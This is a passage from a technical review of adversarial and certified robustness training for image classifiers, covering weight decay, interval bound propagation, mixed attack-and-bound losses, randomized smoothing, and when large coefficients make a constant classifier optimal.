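Another possible explanation is the effective learning rate, which is 25 times higher when the weights are five times shorter at the same η. Putting the adaptive rule into the earlier balance gives a relative step of 2$\lambda_{\text{awd}}$, or 4.4% at $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$ = 0.022, compared with 1.3% for the best fixed decay at η = 0.1. This formula doesn't contain the learning rate, which would fit the claim by Ghiasi and colleagues that their method is less sensitive to it. This report does not test whether the larger step also causes the robustness.

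### Weight decay without adversarial training

In ordinary training, the effect of weight decay on robustness depends on how the attacker gets information about the model. Zimmer and Karame studied attackers who cannot see the model's weights or gradients. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on substitute models and hopes they also fool the target. A query attacker sends inputs to the target and uses its answers to search for a change to the input that fools it.

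Unlike all the experiments above, the November 2025 study used no adversarial examples in training. Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with weight decays from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². They attacked 1,000 test images at ε = 8/255, using ten substitute models for the transfer attack and Square Attack with 500 queries for the query attack. The table shows six of the 18 values for a single network, averaged over three runs.

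| Weight decay | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 89% | 17% | 29% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 94% | 1% | 32% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 93% | 0% | 33% |
| 1 × 10⁻² | 79% | 11% | 16% |

Against transfer attacks, a very small weight decay works best, the opposite of the pattern in PGD training. The 41% is an outlier, since the weight decays on either side gave 27% and 18%, but every weight decay up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ gave at least 16%. Zimmer and Karame explain the pattern through smoothness, meaning how gradually the loss changes as the input changes. Weight decay makes models smoother, and the gradients of smooth models tend to point in similar directions, so an attack on one is more likely to work on another. However, their substitute models used default settings, and an attacker who also trained substitutes with a very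 small weight decay might do better.

Zimmer and Karame conclude that more weight decay helps against query attacks, because a smoother model forces the attacker to make a larger change. Their results for a single network do not show this clearly, since accuracy moves between 23% and 34% without a trend until the weight decay coefficient λ reaches 8 × 10⁻³, where it drops to 16%. The evidence is better for groups of networks that train on separate parts of the data and average their logits. With five networks and evenly divided data, accuracy under query attack rose from 31% at λ = 10⁻⁶ to 47% at 10⁻³, while accuracy under transfer attack fell from 65% to 12%.

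These accuracies are little guide to robustness against an attacker who can compute the model's gradients. Finlay and Oberman's ordinary CIFAR-10 network had almost no robustness to such an attacker at this radius. Adversarial training also protects better than adjusting weight decay against the two weaker attackers. Even after a joint search over weight decay and three other settings, the single network was 18 points less accurate than an adversarially trained model under transfer attack and 38 points less under query attack.

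## How are provable worst-case bounds weighted during training?

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training against one doesn't prove robustness. Certified training adds an upper bound on that loss, usually from interval bound propagation (IBP). This bound is loose, and giving it full weight greatly reduces clean accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) tuned a range of such methods on CIFAR-10 in *CTBENCH*. The method with the highest certified accuracy combined the loss on attacked inputs with an IBP loss, weighted 99 to 1 at a radius of 2/255 and equally at 8/255.

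### Passing intervals through a network

IBP starts with a range for each input value, from ε below it to ε above it, and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. It stores each range as a center μ and a radius *r*. A linear layer with weights *W* and biases *b* changes them to

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |*W*| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of the range separately.

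For the input *x* = (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, two hidden units that compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.1 have centers of 1.0 and 0.1. Both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 and −0.1 to 0.3. The ReLUs leave the first range unchanged and raise the lower end of the second to 0. Each unit's radius in this layer is ε times the sum of its absolute weights, which is also the amount an attacker can subtract from the margin of a linear classifier.

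Now let the margin be 10*h*₁ − 20*h*₂ − 3, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs. IBP combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂ and gets 8 − 6 − 3 = −1. No allowed input produces this margin, because *h*₁ is lowest when *x*₁ is 0.5 and *h*₂ is highest when *x*₁ is 0.7. The worst input is (0.7, 0.3).

| | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 5 | 0.007 |
| True worst input | 1 | 0.313 |
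| IBP bound | −1 | 1.313 |

The model classifies every allowed input correctly, but IBP cannot certify it, and the IBP loss is four times the true worst-case loss.

The error compounds with depth. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, illustrate this with a layer that rotates a square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. After ten such layers the box is 32 times as wide, although the square is still the same size.

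IBP's advantage is speed. A training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one, while a step with ten-step PGD takes eleven times as long. Tighter bounds exist, but they don't reliably train better models. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds for the final output, certified 57.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, while IBP certified 56.0%. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP certified 32.6% and IBP certified 35.3%. They cite earlier work that attributes the worse results to the rougher loss surfaces that tighter bounds create.

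### The original objective and its schedules

Gowal and colleagues, who helped establish IBP training in 2018, mixed the bounded loss with the clean loss. Morawiecki and colleagues give their objective as

$$\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon),y)$$

Here *z* is the clean logits and ẑ(ε) is the worst-case logits that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The weight κ starts at 1, which gives ordinary training, and falls gradually to ½. In the general objective used earlier, β = (1 − κ)/κ rises from 0 to 1. The radius ε also rises from zero, over 150 epochs on CIFAR-10.

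Both schedules address the enormous bounded loss that an untrained network can have at the full radius because its intervals widen from layer to layer. Training can reduce this loss by shrinking the weights or by switching units off, since a ReLU whose whole input range is negative always outputs zero. Mao and colleagues note that IBP training systematically switches units off and that these units are hard to reactivate. Starting with a small radius and a small weight on the bound lets the network learn to classify while the intervals are still narrow.

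The schedules must be chosen carefully. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, IBP training of a small network failed to converge when Morawiecki and colleagues raised the radius 2.5 times faster than Gowal and colleagues had. Training sometimes failed even with the original schedule. With a large network on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, clean error soon fell to about 20%, but certified accuracy stayed at zero for over 100 epochs.

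### A penalty on the hidden intervals

In the failed MNIST run, the widths of the hidden intervals never settled. In successful runs they did, even though nothing in the objective referred to them directly. Morawiecki and colleagues therefore added the squared widths to the objective:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\overline z_k-\underline z_k\|^2$$

where $\overline z_k$ and $\underline z_k$ are the upper and lower bounds at layer *k*. The term gives every layer its own reason to keep its intervals narrow, so early layers no longer depend only on a signal from the output. With it, the MNIST run converged on the faster schedule. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy after 100 epochs was more than 20 points higher than with plain IBP.

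The final results are mixed. The next table gives clean and certified accuracy for several networks, converted from error rates.

| Dataset, radius and network | IBP: clean | IBP: certified | Added term: clean | Added term: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, medium | 81.1% | 0% | 50.7% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, large | 59.5% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 36.1% |
| SVHN, 8/255, medium | 63.4% | 44.1% | 78.5% | 45.7% |
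| SVHN, 8/255, large | 80.0% | 47.6% | 57.4% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4, large | 98.3% | 85.0% | 98.4% | 84.4% |

The added term let the medium CIFAR-10 network certify some images, where plain IBP had certified none, but it made the large SVHN network worse on both measures. Morawiecki and colleagues suspect that their largest networks overfit, because they kept a training schedule tuned for plain IBP. The penalty may also have been too strong, since its coefficient is implicitly 1 and a sum over all hidden units tends to grow with the size of the network. Accuracy on the training images would help to separate the two explanations, since overfitting would leave it high.

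There is also reason to be cautious about the absolute CIFAR-10 figures. The small network reached 39.9% certified accuracy with the added term. Six years later, Mao and colleagues used a larger network and a much stronger verifier, but none of their methods exceeded 35.4% at the same radius.

Later work stabilized IBP in other ways. Mao and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues (2021) with scaling the starting weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate, adding a penalty that controls which units are active, and placing batch normalization before every ReLU. Mao and colleagues use all three techniques but still raise the radius gradually, over the first 20 of 70 epochs on MNIST.

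### What the convergence theorem assumes

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that IBP training can reach zero certified error on the training set. They study a two-layer ReLU network with one output for two classes. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps trains only the first layer, while the output weights stay at random values of +1 or −1. The perturbation radius is constant throughout training. The proof also requires that no allowed perturbation can make two training inputs point in the same direction.

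Under these assumptions, training succeeds with probability at least 1 − *p* if the radius is small enough and the hidden layer is wide enough. Leaving out constants and a further limit on ε, the conditions on the radius and the width *m* are

$$\varepsilon<\frac{p^2s^2}{d^{2.5}n^4},\qquad m\ge\left(\frac{d^{1.5}n^4}{p^2s^2-\varepsilon\,d^{2.5}n^4}\right)^2$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* the number of input values. The quantity *s* is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how different examples pull on the weights, and it is near zero when two examples pull almost identically. These conditions follow the steps of the proof. The theorem as printed has a plus sign in the width condition and *n*³ in the radius condition, which don't match the derivation.

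The required network width *m* grows as the perturbation radius ε approaches its limit, and beyond that limit the theorem gives no guarantee at any width. A wider network can train longer, by a factor that grows with √*m*, before its weights move too far for the proof to apply. But the bound on the initial IBP loss contains a term that grows with ε√*m*, so extra width no longer helps above a certain ε.

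The limit is far below any radius of practical interest. With 784 input values, as in MNIST, and 1,000 examples, *d*²·⁵*n*⁴ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. The theorem therefore cannot explain why IBP works at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, but Wang and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they trained two-layer networks with a fixed radius to separate handwritten 2s from 5s. At ε = 0.04, the error was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden units, and at larger radii it was close to 50%, no better than guessing. Training with a schedule works at much larger radii, but Wang and colleagues leave the effect of schedules to future work.

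### Mixing an attack with a bound

Newer methods combine the attack and the bound, with a coefficient that shifts training between them. SABR first runs PGD to find a damaging input, then propagates a small box around that input instead of the full range of allowed changes. Its coefficient λ is the radius of the small box as a fraction of ε and is unrelated to the norm penalty coefficient. As λ approaches 0, the method becomes PGD training, and at λ = 1 it propagates the full range.

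MTL-IBP keeps the full range but mixes two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}}$$

With the losses from the worked example and a perfect attack, α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.99 × 0.313 + 0.01 × 1.313 = 0.323, barely above the attacked loss. At α = 0.5, the loss is 0.813.

Neither training loss is a reliable upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so robustness has to be proved after training by a complete verifier. The verifier splits the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are on or off until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Mao and colleagues allow up to 1,000 seconds per image. For their MTL-IBP network at 2/255, IBP alone certified 0.6% of test images and the complete verifier certified 64.4%. For their IBP-trained network, the figures were 54.2% and 56.0%. Training heavily on the IBP loss makes its bounds nearly exact but lowers the network's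 accuracy.

### How much weight should the bound get?

Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network with each method and tuned the coefficients for certified accuracy. The table runs from no weight on the bound to full weight.

| Training | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 2/255: under attack | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified | 8/255: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
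| PGD | 88.7% | ≈ 0% | 72.4% | 78.7% | ≈ 0% | 35.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 65.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 35.5% |

At 2/255, Mao and colleagues also varied the coefficients of SABR and MTL-IBP to compare clean and certified accuracy. Reducing the influence of a heavily weighted bound at first improved both, but past an optimum, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell sharply. The PGD row is the extreme case, which uses no bound. It has the highest clean accuracy at 2/255, and the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, yet 72.4% of test images survived AutoAttack, more than for any certified method. Reducing the bound's influence past the optimum therefore mainly makes robustness harder to prove, and choosing a model by its accuracy under attack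 would not reveal this loss.

The best coefficient changes so much with the perturbation radius that a value tuned at one radius is a poor starting point for another. SABR did best with λ = 0.1 at 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at 8/255. The network for 2/255 was trained at a radius of 3/255, so the propagated boxes had radii of 0.3/255 and 5.6/255, a 19-fold difference. The best α for MTL-IBP was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

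At 8/255 there is also less to gain. Over three runs, certified accuracy averaged 35.0% for IBP and 35.2% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2, so the methods are indistinguishable on this measure. MTL-IBP's advantage is in clean accuracy, which is five points higher.

Adding a weighted clean loss matters mainly at small radii. Mao and colleagues multiplied the clean loss by 1 − *w* and the robust loss by *w*, and tested *w* from 0.7 to 1. When the radius was small, values below 1 could improve both clean and certified accuracy by a large margin. At 2/255 they chose *w* = 0.9 for MTL-IBP. With α = 0.01, this gives the clean, attacked and IBP losses weights of 0.1, 0.891 and 0.009. At 8/255 every method did best without the clean loss.

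Penalizing the absolute values of the weights adds little to IBP, whose bounds already widen as those values grow. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, a penalty coefficient of 10⁻⁶ raised certified accuracy from 55.5% to 56.0%, which is within the variation between runs, and a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁶ lowered it to 54.1%. At 8/255, even a coefficient of 10⁻⁶ lowered certified accuracy from 35.3% to 34.4%.

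As with weight decay, careful tuning narrows the differences between methods. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracy of IBP was 93.1%. The new code gave 93.2% with the same settings and 93.8% after tuning. IBP had failed to certify 8% more images than the best newer method, but only 2.5% more after both were tuned. Mao and colleagues report accuracy on the validation set, as is usual in this field, so all the tuned figures may be slightly optimistic.

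### When the bound is too large to mix

On deep networks the IBP loss can be so large that no fixed α works. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) shows that the MTL-IBP loss then either explodes or barely reflects the bound. Suppose the attacked loss is 1 and the IBP loss is a million. With α = 0.1 the mixture is about 100,000, almost all of it from the bound. With α = 10⁻⁶ the mixture is about 2, but once the IBP loss has fallen to 100, reducing it to zero would lower the mixture by only 0.0001, which gives almost no incentive to tighten the bound further.

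Exp-IBP multiplies the losses instead of adding them:

$$\ell_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\ell_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

At α = 0.1, an IBP loss of a million contributes a factor of 4.0 and an IBP loss of 100 contributes a factor of 1.6, so the bound still affects the total loss without overwhelming the attack loss. The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two losses, so it responds to relative changes, like Johnson and Rim's rescaling rule. On an 18-layer network trained at 8/255 without gradually increasing the radius, Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy with IBP bounds alone, while MTL-IBP reached practically none.

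De Palma and colleagues also propose ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less compute because it needs one pass through the network where IBP needs two. It passes the input widths, 2ε each, through a copy of the network with weights replaced by their absolute values and no biases or ReLUs, then adds up the output widths. In the worked example, both hidden widths are 0.4, so the penalty is 10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.4 = 12. The IBP interval for the margin is narrower, running from −1 to 9 for a width of 10, because the ReLU cuts off part of one hidden range.

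The penalty is added to the attacked loss with its own coefficient, whose right size is hard to guess. Doubling every weight in a plain 18-layer network multiplies the penalty by 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, so the coefficient would have to shrink by the same factor to keep the balance. A search for the coefficient should therefore cover powers of ten and continue downward until the penalty has no effect, because a grid that suits a shallow network may contain only values far too large for a deep one.

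ForwAbs can help even when nobody needs a proof of robustness. De Palma and colleagues trained the 18-layer network on single-step attacks, which led to catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under multi-step attacks fell to almost zero about halfway through training at 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. ForwAbs, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP could all prevent this, and for each method they showed the run with the smallest coefficient that did. At 8/255, Exp-IBP prevented overfitting only with a very tight bound, and its accuracy under attack was lower than with the other two methods. A strong penalty on the absolute weights did not tighten the IBP bounds nearly as much as ForwAbs, so the benefit does not come simply from small weights.

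### A collapse between β = 20 and β = 24

Randomized smoothing, a different kind of certificate, gives the clearest published example of a coefficient that works up to a point and then suddenly fails. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network predicts most often. A larger majority guarantees that the answer stays the same within a larger radius around the image, except for a small chance of error in estimating the majority.

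Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, train with a mixture of normal and uniform noise and add β times a consistency term to the loss. This term is the KL divergence between the predictions under mixed and normal noise, plus the KL divergence between those under mixed and uniform noise. Computing it requires no attack or interval bound. Like the robustness term in TRADES, it is zero for any network that gives the same output for every input. They tested 13 values of β on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The average certified radius below is for Euclidean changes and counts misclassified images as zero.

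| β | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 0.570 |
| 4 | 58.2% | 0.749 |
| 10 | 55.2% | 0.741 |
| 20 | 51.6% | 0.751 |
| 24 | 9.4% | 0.215 |

From β = 6 to β = 20, clean accuracy wandered between 51% and 55% and the radius hardly changed.

Nandi and colleagues mention the drop without explaining it, but their numbers are almost exactly what a constant classifier would produce. Such a model would be right on about a tenth of the images and would give every noisy copy of an image the same label. With the standard 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, a unanimous vote at their noise level of 0.60 certifies a radius of 0.60 × 3.81 = 2.29. Multiplying by an accuracy of 0.094 gives 0.215, the value in the table. The reported average radius for changes limited by the sum of their absolute values is also 0.215, as expected for a constant classifier. The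 table omits the loss, so it is unclear whether the constant output minimized the objective at β = 24 or training merely got stuck there.

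## When does a large coefficient make a constant classifier the best solution?

A constant classifier is the best solution when any nonzero weights would increase the worst-case term and the penalties by more than they reduce the classification loss. For a linear classifier trained on worst-case inputs, this happens above a perturbation radius that depends only on averages of the training data. If the same model is trained with TRADES, no finite β makes zero weights optimal, although a large β removes nearly all of the model's confidence. Weight decay can make zero weights optimal only in a network with at least one hidden layer, where it adds to the effect of the radius.

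### The theorem for linear classifiers

Liu and colleagues consider a linear classifier with *K* classes and no biases. If all its weights are zero, it gives every class a probability of 1/*K*, and its loss is log *K* whatever the attacker does. Their Theorem 1 concerns the set of weights *W* that cannot be rescaled to give a worst-case loss below log *K*. This set grows with the radius ε, because a larger radius can raise the worst-case loss of *W* but not the loss of zero weights. Above some radius the set contains every *W*, so zero weights minimize the worst-case loss and training produces a constant classifier.

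The proof's formula for this radius depends on *W* and grows without limit as the weights shrink, so it does not provide one radius for all weights, but a simpler argument does. If ε is at least the norm of the input *x*, the attacker can move *x* to zero, where every linear model without biases gives all classes the same score. The worst-case loss is then at least log *K* for every *W*. The same bound holds for a whole dataset if ε is at least the largest input norm. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that can mean a radius close to 1, though the exact threshold is usually much lower.

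### The exact threshold for two classes

For two classes labeled *y* = ±1, the dual norm gives the worst-case logistic loss exactly. Moving the weights a small distance *t* from zero in a direction *v* changes the average loss to

$$\log 2+\frac{t}{2}\big(\varepsilon\|v\|_*-a^\top v\big)+\text{terms of order }t^2,\qquad a=\mathbb{E}[yx]$$

The vector *a* is the average input after flipping the sign of every example with label −1. The loss is convex, so zero is the minimum exactly when no direction has a negative slope. Among directions with a dual norm of 1, the largest value of *a*·*v* is the size of *a* in the attacker's own norm. Zero weights are therefore optimal exactly when

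$$\|\mathbb{E}[yx]\|\le\varepsilon$$

For a maximum-norm attacker, the left side is the largest absolute entry of 𝔼[*yx*]. If 𝔼[*yx*] = (0.30, 0.05), the threshold is ε = 0.30. At ε = 0.25, increasing the first weight from zero changes the loss at a rate of (0.25 − 0.30)/2 = −0.025, so training moves away from zero. At ε = 0.35, the rate is +0.025, and training returns to zero. In the one-weight example of Liu and colleagues described earlier, |*a*| is 1, so the classifier could learn at a radius of 0.6 but not at 1.2.

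The same threshold applies to squared error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that zero weights are optimal exactly when

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1}$$

where the rows of *X* are the inputs and ‖*y*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute targets. With targets of ±1, that sum is the number of examples, and the right side becomes ‖𝔼[*yx*]‖. The two losses agree because only their slopes at zero matter, and the size of the slope cancels.

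As ε grows, the best weights can shrink to zero gradually or jump there. With logistic loss, one weight, *a* = 0.3 and an average squared input of 1, the best weight falls gradually, from about 0.6 at ε = 0 to 0.22 at ε = 0.2 and 0.02 at ε = 0.29. Ribeiro and colleagues show that squared error can produce a jump. Suppose the model predicts α for a single example with a target of 1 and an input of Euclidean length 1. The worst-case error is |1 − α| + ε|α|, so the best prediction is 1, a perfect fit, when ε is below 1, and 0 when ε is above 1.

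### Biases and more than two classes

A bias adds a constant to a class's score, and the attacker cannot change it. With biases, the best constant classifier predicts the class frequencies. Let πₖ be the frequency of class *k* and μₖ its average input. If the weights of class *k* move in the direction *vₖ*, the slope of the worst-case loss is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\big(\varepsilon\|u_k\|_*-u_k^\top\mu_k\big),\qquad u_k=v_k-\sum_j\pi_jv_j$$

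This is never negative exactly when some point lies within ε of every class average. So zero weights are optimal when the attacker can move the average input of every class to the same point.

For a maximum-norm attacker, the threshold is half the largest gap between the highest and lowest class averages at any single input coordinate. If the pixel with the largest gap has class averages of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.35.

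The formula without biases can be misleading when one class is more common. Suppose 90% of the examples have label 1 and both classes have an average of 0.5 at the only pixel. Then 𝔼[*yx*] is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so training keeps a nonzero weight up to a radius of 0.4. The weight reflects only that label 1 is more common. With a bias, this threshold radius is zero because the class averages are equal.

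### A constant optimum does not mean that robustness is impossible

Zero weights can minimize the training loss even when a robust classifier exists. Suppose a model has one weight and no bias, and *yx* is 0.4 for 90% of the examples and −1.5 for the rest. At ε = 0.3, any positive weight classifies 90% of the examples correctly under attack. But the best weight is zero, because ε is above the threshold of 0.21, the average of *yx*. Near zero, each unit of weight lowers the average loss by 0.045 through the common examples and raises it by 0.09 through the rare ones, because the logistic loss grows with how far an example is on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

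A constant classifier cannot be the best solution if some linear classifier with weights *v* gets every training example right under attack. Every example then satisfies *y*(*v*·*x*) > ε‖*v*‖\*. Averaging over the examples gives *a*·*v* > ε‖*v*‖\*, where *a* is the mean of *yx*, so the loss falls when the weights move from zero toward *v*.

### Which penalties matter at zero

The attack can hold the weights at exactly zero because the loss it adds grows in proportion to the size of the weights, as does the reduction in classification loss. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights grows in the same way. Adding 0.05 times that sum to the example with 𝔼[*yx*] = (0.30, 0.05) lowers the threshold from ε = 0.30 to 0.20. The attack contributes a slope of ε/2 and the penalty a slope of 0.05, so the penalty has the same effect as increasing the radius by 0.10.

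A squared penalty has no slope at zero, so it leaves the threshold at ε = 0.30. It still shrinks the weights when ε is below the threshold. In the one-weight example with ε = 0.2, weight decay with λ = 0.25 reduces the best weight from about 0.22 to 0.10.

Ribeiro and colleagues saw this difference in real data when they fitted linear models to ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. Over much of the range, training against a Euclidean attacker gave weights very similar to those from ridge regression, which adds a squared penalty. But at large radii the adversarially trained weights were exactly zero, while a larger ridge penalty only brings the weights closer to zero.

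The next table applies the slope calculation to one weight with *a* = 0.3, no bias and logistic loss.

| Objective | Added cost near zero grows with | Zero is optimal when |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss alone | \|*w*\| | ε ≥ 0.3 |
| Clean loss + β × adversarial loss | \|*w*\| | ε ≥ 0.3(1 + β)/β |
| Clean loss + λ\|*w*\| | \|*w*\| | λ ≥ 0.15 |
| Clean loss + (λ/2)*w*² | *w*² | never |
| TRADES | *w*² | never |

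In the second row, an equal mixture has β = 1 and a threshold of 0.6, twice that of the adversarial loss alone. Keeping the clean loss in the objective therefore protects against a constant solution, and raising β removes this protection.

An unsquared input-gradient penalty also has a nonzero slope when the weight is zero. A coefficient μ of 0.3 or more makes a zero weight a local minimum here, but that may not be the best solution because the objective is not convex. If *yx* is 0.3 for every example, a very large weight brings both the loss and its gradient close to zero at the training inputs, but an attacker with a radius of 0.4 could still change every prediction.

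### TRADES with a very large β

When the clean and attacked scores, *s* and *s*′, are close to zero, the KL divergence in TRADES is about (*s* − *s*′)²/8. An attacker can change the score of a one-weight model by ε|*w*|, so with *q* = 𝔼[*x*²] the objective near zero is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{aw}{2}+\frac{(q+\beta\varepsilon^2)\,w^2}{8}\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad w\approx\frac{2a}{q+\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

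For *a* = 0.3, *q* = 1 and ε = 0.2, the best weight falls as β rises:

| β | Best weight | Probability of label 1 at *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 64.6% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 61.9% |
| 60 | 0.18 | 54.4% |
| 600 | 0.024 | 50.6% |

The weight always stays positive, so the predicted labels are the same in all four rows, and only the confidence disappears.

With several inputs, a large β can also change the decisions. Take 𝔼[*yx*] = (0.30, 0.05) again, with uncorrelated inputs whose average squares are 1, and a maximum-norm attacker with ε = 0.2. The robustness term depends on the squared sum of the absolute weights, so once the first weight is nonzero, moving the second away from zero immediately increases the term. At β = 5 and above, this increase outweighs the reduction in clean loss from using the second input, so the second weight is exactly zero. TRADES then drops a weak but useful input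 and keeps the strong one, which can lower clean accuracy long before the classifier becomes constant.

In the alternating-label example from Zhang and colleagues, a very large β leads to a constant classifier. The example allows any function of the input and has no gaps between the classes, so wherever the predicted label changes, some inputs are exposed to attack. A linear model, by contrast, can only rescale its weights or shift weight from one input feature to another.

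### Why one trained model is not a fair comparison

Comparing a trained model with a constant classifier can underestimate the β at which the constant classifier becomes the best solution. Suppose a ten-class model has a cross-entropy of 0.5 and a KL of 0.15. Its TRADES objective is 0.5 + 0.15β, and a constant classifier's is ln 10, or about 2.30. The constant classifier has the lower objective above β = 12, but a less confident version of the trained model may have a lower objective than both.

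Suppose the correct logit leads nine equal logits by 2.63 on every image, and the attack reduces this lead to about 1.52. These leads give the losses above. Multiplying all the logits by ½ or ⅒ does not change any predicted class, with or without the attack.

| Model | Cross-entropy | KL | Objective, β = 20 | Objective, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.150 | 3.50 | 15.50 |
| Logits × ½ | 1.23 | 0.029 | 1.81 | 4.13 |
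| Logits × ⅒ | 2.07 | 0.0007 | 2.08 | 2.13 |
| Constant | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Halving the logits gives the best result in the table at β = 20, and dividing them by ten gives the best result at β = 100. Every model except the constant one classifies all the attacked images correctly.

The argument holds for any network whose correct logit is, on average, above the mean of its logits. Multiplying the logits by a small number *c* lowers the cross-entropy below ln 10 by an amount proportional to *c*, while the KL grows in proportion to *c*². For any finite β, a small enough *c* therefore gives a lower loss than the constant classifier, so without a norm penalty a constant classifier is never the exact optimum of TRADES for such a network.

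With weight decay too, comparing zero weights with a single trained network can underestimate the threshold λ above which zero weights are the best solution. Ghiasi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a fixed λ of 0.00089, which gave the weight norm of 35.6 and classification loss of about 0.02 reported earlier. Zero weights would have a lower objective than this network above λ = 0.0036, about four times the λ used. But their adaptively trained network, with a norm of 7.1 and a loss of about 0.06, has a lower objective than zero weights up to λ = 0.089. The threshold is therefore at least 100 times the fixed λ, although training may fail at a much smaller value.

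### How ε and λ combine in a network with one hidden layer

When a model multiplies two sets of weights, weight decay has a nonzero slope at zero as a function of their product. One example is the score *u*(*v*·*x*), where *u* is a single output weight and *v* is a vector, trained with a penalty of (λ/2)(*u*² + |*v*|²) against a Euclidean attacker. Only the product *w* = *uv* affects the predictions. For a given *w*, the penalty is smallest when |*u*| = |*v*|, where it equals λ|*w*|.

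The squared penalty on the two layers therefore acts as an unsquared penalty on their product. Near zero, moving *w* toward *a* = 𝔼[*yx*] changes the adversarial loss plus the penalty at a rate of −|*a*|/2 + ε/2 + λ. Zero is optimal exactly when

$$\lambda\ge\frac{|a|-\varepsilon}{2}$$

For |*a*| = 1, the threshold for λ is 0.5 without an attack, 0.3 at ε = 0.4, and 0.1 at ε = 0.8. With λ = 0.2, zero is not optimal at ε = 0.4 but is optimal at ε = 0.6 or above. For a maximum-norm attacker, the threshold is half the Euclidean length of the vector obtained by subtracting ε from the absolute value of each entry of *a* and replacing negative results with zero.

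This interaction is small at common values of λ. In this model, weight decay with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ lowers the threshold radius by only 0.001.

If TRADES replaces the adversarial loss, zero is optimal for any β when λ ≥ |*a*|/2. The KL term has no slope at zero, so it does not change the threshold.

*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proves a matching result for squared error without an attacker. It covers two-layer networks without activation functions, where the layers' penalties have separate coefficients γᵤ and γ_w and no factor of ½. Zero weights are optimal exactly when ‖𝔼[*xy*]‖² ≤ γᵤγ_w, for any number of hidden units. In the notation above, with equal coefficients, this condition is λ ≥ 2|*a*|. The threshold is four times the logistic one because squared error is four times as steep as the logistic loss when the output is zero.

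### Why deeper networks can collapse suddenly

Ziyin and colleagues prove that in networks with two or more hidden layers, weight decay of any positive strength makes zero a local minimum. For three weights with a product of ρ, the smallest possible penalty is (3λ/2)ρ^(2/3). The slope of this penalty is infinite at zero, so a tiny ρ always adds more penalty than it takes off the rest of the loss. A larger ρ may still be better than zero, in which case the best solution can jump from that value to zero as a coefficient rises.

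Adding this penalty to the TRADES approximation makes β matter. In the one-input example, with *a* = 0.3, *q* = 1 and ε = 0.2, zero becomes the best solution at about

$$\lambda\ge\frac{a^{4/3}}{4\,(q+\beta\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}}$$

At λ = 0.03, a constant classifier becomes the best solution near β = 92. Just below that value, the best product is about 0.064, and a model that predicted the right label for most inputs at a smaller β still does. Just above it, the product is zero and the output is constant. This could explain a sudden drop like the one in the randomized smoothing results of Nandi and colleagues, whose consistency term also has no slope at zero. Testing this explanation would require the losses, which their table doesn't include.

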